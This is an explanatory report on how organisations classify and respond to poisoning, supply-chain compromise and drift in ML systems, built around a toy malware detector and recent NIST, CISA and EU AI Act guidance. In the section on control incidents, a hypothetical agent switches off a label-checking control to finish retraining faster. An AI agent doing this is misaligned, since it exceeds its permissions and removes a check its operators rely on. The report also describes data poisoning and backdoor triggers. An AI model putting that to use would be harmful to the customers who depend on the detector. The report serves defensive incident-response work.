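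Provenance can still strengthen the evidence from speed. In the invented example, suppose the changed files come mainly from one new source in 80% of attacks and 10% of harmless changes, regardless of speed. Among the 308 abrupt alarms, about 11 attacks and 29 harmless changes would fit this pattern. An abrupt alarm that fits it would therefore have about a 28% chance of being an attack, compared with 4.5% for abrupt alarms in general.

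The company could also buy a second malware feed and compare the two. If both begin to include the same new kind of malware, the malware in circulation has probably changed. If only one does, the cause probably lies with that provider, but the company can't tell from the comparison whether it is an attack, a mistake or a different group of customers. Agreement is weak evidence of real change if both providers copy files from the same public platform, because both would pass on the same poisoned files. The company could train a separate detector on each feed and compare their results, although NCSC-NZ and its partners acknowledge that the extra work may not be practical where the risk is low.

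A protected reference set is a fixed collection of files whose labels the company has checked carefully. The company never trains on these files, and nobody who supplies or handles training data can alter them. An unchanged detector that gives consistent verdicts will always get the same score on this set. If its score changes, the cause is in the detector or the software around it. If its score stays the same but it does worse on live files, the live files or their labels have changed.

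The reference set is also useful for judging a retrained detector. In the toy example, the original eight files could serve as this set. The poisoned threshold of 9 misses two malicious files among them, so it scores worse than the correct threshold of 7. It would not score worse on a test set from the poisoned feed.

A worse score on the reference set after retraining doesn't prove poisoning, because the reference labels may be out of date. If analysts now consider the browser add-ons malicious, a detector that has correctly learned the new policy will disagree with a reference set that still labels them harmless. The company has to update the set from time to time, and each update gives someone a chance to corrupt it. A small set can also miss targeted attacks, since only two or three of 1,000 reference files might belong to the malware family that an attacker wants the detector to let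 through.

Tests before release can prevent harm even when nobody knows what caused a change. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to keep external data on isolated systems and test it before moving it to internal ones. The malware company could likewise test a retrained detector in isolation and deploy it only if it performs well enough on both the reference set and recent files. Such tests can reveal a broad loss of accuracy, whether it comes from poisoning or mistakes. They are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because testers who don't know the trigger probably won't include it.

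Gradual poisoning can also go undetected if the company compares each detector only with the previous one. Suppose the company allows the share of reference malware detected to fall by up to one percentage point with each monthly release. A detector that initially finds 98% of that malware could find only 86% after twelve releases and still pass every test. To catch this, the company should also compare each release with the earliest version it trusts.

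## What depends on the category an event is given?

Suppose the malware-detection company deploys a retrained detector that misses 8% of malware, when the old one missed about 2%. The company's next steps depend on the cause, which it doesn't yet know. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to understand what went wrong with an AI system. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term plan, written before deployment, for containing problems during those weeks. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, similarly advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without stopping the service and what would happen if they did nothing.

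The malware company could sensibly start by putting last month's detector back into service and keeping copies of the new one, its training files and the machines that trained it.

### One event, three diagnoses

Any of three causes could produce the same rise in missed malware:

- *Supply-chain compromise*: intruders replaced the feed provider's download package, and their code raised the finished detector's threshold.
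- *Data poisoning*: an outside contributor sent the provider malware labelled harmless, and the company trained on it.
- *Data drift*: a new malware family began to spread in the week of the retraining, and the timing was a coincidence.

A reasonable response to each would look like this:

| | Supply-chain compromise | Data poisoning | Data drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The security team, the provider's security team and whoever manages the contract | Data scientists and security analysts, with the provider's help | Data scientists and malware analysts |
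| Evidence to keep | The package with its hash and signature, disk copies of the training machines, network logs | The exact monthly release, each version of the training set, both detectors, the provider's records of contributors | The missed files, their dates and correct labels, monthly statistics on incoming files |
| What to repair | Rebuild the machines, replace the package, revoke any credentials the code could reach, restore the detector | Remove the false files, check the contributor's other submissions, retrain from a clean version | Label examples of the new family and retrain |
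| Whom to tell | The provider, customers, and authorities where the law requires it | The provider, customers, and authorities where the law requires it | Customers, if they are exposed; usually no authority |

Restoring the old detector helps after a supply-chain compromise or data poisoning, as long as the intruders can't reach it. It doesn't help with drift, because the old detector wasn't trained on the new family either. The company can check whether restoring it would help by running both detectors on the same recent files.

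### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Mistaking poisoning for drift could be especially harmful, because the company would retrain on the false labels. In the toy example, four mislabelled files moved the threshold from 7 to 9, and adding eight correctly labelled malicious files brought it back to 7. Suppose the company diagnoses drift and counts every file in the newest release twice, so that the detector adapts faster. The four mislabelled files are in that release, while the eight correctly labelled ones come from an older archive. A threshold of 7 now gives eight errors, 8 gives seven and 9 gives six, so training selects 9 again.

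The company may also lose evidence. If it treats the event as routine maintenance, it may overwrite the old training set and let its logs expire. The provider doesn't hear about the false labels either, so other buyers keep training on them.

If the company instead mistakes drift for an attack, it may stop accepting new data until the investigation ends, including the samples that could solve the problem. Meanwhile, more malicious files reach its customers undetected. Suppose customers receive 1,000 malicious files a day. A rise in the miss rate from 2% to 8% means 60 more missed files a day, or 1,260 over a three-week investigation.

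The kind of attack the company suspects also matters. If it mistakes the tampered package for data poisoning, its data scientists may delete suspicious files and retrain on a machine that still runs the intruders' code. The code then raises the next detector's threshold too.

### A list of components

A bill of materials lists what a system was built from, much like the ingredients on a food packet. In May 2026 CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, with the European Commission, published a set of minimum elements for such a list for AI systems. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) presents them as recommendations and states that they are not mandatory. There are 50 elements in seven groups:

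| Group | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with what tool, with a digital signature |
| System | 9 | Components, producer, version, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Identity, version, hash, training methods, known limitations, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Content, provenance, hash, statistical properties, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
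| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contact information, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security metrics and operational measures such as uptime |

These elements add to those for ordinary software, which the US and its partners updated that July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the AI list could also help organisations meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

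The list is most useful when somebody already knows about a problem. If the feed provider announces a break-in, the malware company can look up which of its detectors were trained on the feed, and its customers can check whether they run one. The provenance element could also help before the company buys the feed. It covers how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data, so an accurate entry would include the fact that outsiders can submit labelled files. The statistical properties would give the company a baseline for measuring drift.

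But neither the list nor the hash in it can show whether the labels are true. The list is also an awkward fit for a monthly feed, because it has version and timestamp elements for models but not for datasets. If the provider publishes every release at the same web address, the hash may be the only dataset element that reliably distinguishes this month's files from last month's. The examples of operational measures are ones such as uptime and latency, so a list that follows them closely would not record that the detector misses 8% of malware.

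The list may be wrong or incomplete. The Working Group tells anyone compiling it without access to a model file to enter the model's hash as unknown. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can forge a bill of materials, and that a very detailed one could reveal information useful for an attack. The Working Group also acknowledges that a list alone is not enough, and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. Those help with problems that somebody has already found and reported, so they don't help with a newly poisoned release.

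### Contracts and certificates

The malware company can't investigate the false labels without the provider's records of who submitted them. A contract can settle in advance whether the company gets those records. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Model developers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the means of repair, according to ExecutiveGov's account of NIST's report on the workshop. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, a duty to report incidents and commitments to preserve evidence.

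The contract for the monthly feed could usefully require the provider to keep contributor records for, say, a year and to report any break-in or relabelling within a fixed number of days. Requiring advance notice of changes in units or file formats would help with drift that a supplier causes. Alston & Bird also advise requiring vendors to verify the integrity and lawful sourcing of their data. The company should ask for these records when it chooses the feed, because Batzolis and colleagues find that governance evidence concentrates at deployment, long after developers have chosen their data.

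The bill of materials has an element for a producer's security certifications, but these are less useful here because a certificate usually covers the provider's security practices at the time of an audit. It may be good evidence that intruders would have trouble replacing the download package, but it is weak evidence about files that a stranger submitted last week through a page open to anyone.

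Contracts have limits too, because many training sets have no vendor to sign one. For example, developers who train on crawled web pages have no agreement with the people who write comments on those pages.

With ordinary drift there is no supplier to hold to a contract, so the company relies mainly on its own monitoring and a rule about when to retrain. Alston & Bird recommend defining a threshold at which a model must be refreshed. If the detector's threshold were a 5% miss rate, the rise to 8% would trigger retraining automatically, which is dangerous unless someone first checks for poisoning. Guidance on monitoring is also unfinished. A March 2026 NIST report on AI systems in use, based on three workshops and a literature review, found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

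### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. "High-risk" is a legal class that covers, for example, AI used in recruitment and in certain regulated products. The malware detector is probably not high-risk, because under the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. A hospital's X-ray model is more likely to be high-risk.

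Under the article's fifth paragraph, a system's technical defences must, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. The same duty covers model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Act describes model poisoning as an attack on "pre-trained components used in training". This is narrower in one way than the usual definition, because it doesn't mention an employee who changes a finished model's parameters. The paragraph's general duty to resist unauthorised interference by third parties may cover other cases. The description also comes close to that of a supply-chain attack, because developers often get pre-trained components from someone else.

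The fourth paragraph deals with systems that keep learning after they go into service. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The Act calls this a feedback loop, and it doesn't require an attacker. If a detector wrongly passes a file as harmless and the company stores it with that label, the next version will learn from that mistake.

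Poisoning can start such a loop. Suppose the poisoned detector, with its threshold of 9, receives four malicious files with counts of 7, 7, 8 and 8. It passes all four, and the company adds them to the training set as harmless. If the company later deletes the attacker's four files, the four identical false labels it added itself remain, and the threshold stays at 9. To repair the detector, the company would have to address the subjects of both the fourth and fifth paragraphs.

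Article 15 doesn't mention data drift. But a system that becomes much less accurate as its inputs change may no longer perform consistently, and the fourth paragraph also requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in a system's operating environment. A failure classed as drift rather than poisoning would therefore still fall under the article, though the developer would have to explain different measures.

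Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### NIST's two kinds of incident

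At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories on NIST's behalf (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). An AI cybersecurity incident is an attack on the AI system. An AI-induced incident is one in which the system's use or failure causes harm without a compromise of its security. They list both data poisoning and supply-chain compromise in the first category. Drift is not among their examples, but it would fit best under malfunction in the second, which includes operational failures in critical infrastructure.

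For the malware company, this mainly separates drift from the other two diagnoses. It also splits the supply-chain category, because the working definition of a cybersecurity incident, taken from a CISA playbook on sharing security information, requires someone to endanger a system "without lawful authority". If a careless analyst at the feed provider mislabels files, the problem comes from a supplier but is not obviously an attack, so it would probably count as a malfunction if it caused harm.

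The category an event is given could soon determine which guidance a company follows. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It has set no deadlines. For now, a company that diagnoses drift has less guidance to consult than one that diagnoses an attack.

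Workshop participants asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them. They also discussed two problems with evidence. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. The records they need, such as a model's prompts and outputs, may also contain sensitive information that the company would otherwise delete. The malware company has the second problem if the files its detector missed include customers' confidential documents.

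### When an agent acts without instructions

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on official language that ExecutiveGov describes. Two of the centers behind the text had also been renamed. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center had become its Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST still used its center's old name in the invitation to the May workshop.

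The practices introduce the term "control incident". According to a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, this is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed because an adversary is behind them, and they treat prompt injection the same way.

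Suppose the malware company uses an agent to run its monthly retraining, and the agent switches off the check on new labels. If the agent did this on its own to finish sooner, the event is a control incident. If it did this because someone had planted a backdoor in its model and that month's files contained the trigger, the event is not a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident. The agent's actions and the damage could be the same in both cases, so the category depends only on the cause.

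Two security companies have criticised the exclusion. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga calls it a blind spot for organisations that an agent harms. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which argues that the distinction is hard to apply because investigators usually don't know an agent's intent when an incident happens. They do have the account the agent used, its permissions and a log of its actions. Both companies sell products for this kind of investigation, but BeyondTrust's point is sound, because a well-hidden backdoor may take weeks to find and until then the company can't tell whether the definition applies.

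The definition does less harm than this suggests, because most of the practices are useful whatever the cause. The agencies want organisations to preserve a model's parameters, intermediate versions, working environment and logs, including logs of blocked actions. An investigator would need the same records to look for a backdoor. According to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian news report, the agencies also ask organisations to find the root cause instead of only closing the weakness that the agent used.

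Two of the recovery steps would also suit the malware company, even though its detector is not an agent. One is to replay the incident and confirm that the new controls would have caught it, which the company could do by running the poisoned release through its improved checks before it accepts another release. The other is to make sure that recovery during training doesn't reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect, since retraining on a poisoned release could do both.

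The category still affects what an organisation reports. The agencies ask it to meet its legal duties first, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then to share details of control incidents voluntarily with the NIST and NSA centres. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly distinguishes continuous sharing from formal notification. A report may be due before the organisation knows the cause. A Senate bill mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident, while Brennen expects that finding the cause can take weeks.

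### One label or several tags?

For events that fit more than one category, an incident form could have a single field for the primary label or separate tags for route, intent and effect.

A single label has practical advantages. It can determine who takes charge, which matters in the first hour, when three teams might each assume another is responsible. It makes statistics easy to read because each event counts once and the totals add up. Staff under pressure are also more likely to fill in one field correctly than three.

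But those statistics can mislead. Suppose the company records ten attacks in a year. Six are data poisoning, five of them through suppliers, and the other four are tampered software packages. If each attack gets one label, the report shows six cases of poisoning and four supply-chain compromises. A manager might conclude that most of the attacks did not involve suppliers, when nine of the ten came through them. If each attack can have more than one tag, the same records show nine attacks through suppliers and six that changed training data. These numbers add up to more than ten, so readers have to know not to total them.

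Tags also let the company record what it knows without guessing the rest. The investigation of the falsely labelled files might go like this:

| Day | Route | Intent | Effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unknown | Unknown | More malware missed | Restore last month's detector and preserve evidence |
| 4 | Supplier | Unknown | Training labels changed | Stop training on the feed and ask the provider for its records |
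| 19 | Supplier | Malicious | Training labels changed | Report the attack and retrain without the contributor's files |

A form that allowed only one category would require staff to choose it on the first day. If they chose drift, they might start retraining at once. In the tagged version, they stop using the feed on the fourth day, when they know that its labels are wrong but not whether anybody meant harm. Stopping would also be justified if an analyst had mislabeled the data by mistake.

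Even with tags, the intent may never be known, and two analysts may disagree about the route if a customer sent the files. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI can also have different roles in an incident, such as the target of an attack or a tool for deceiving people, so a form might need a fourth field. But each extra field makes staff more likely to leave some fields blank.

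A company can combine the two methods, since it needs one person in charge more than it needs one diagnosis. It could send every unexplained loss of accuracy to one incident lead, who brings in data scientists and security staff and keeps the tags up to date. If an annual report or a regulator requires a single label, the company can choose it after the investigation and keep the tags alongside it.
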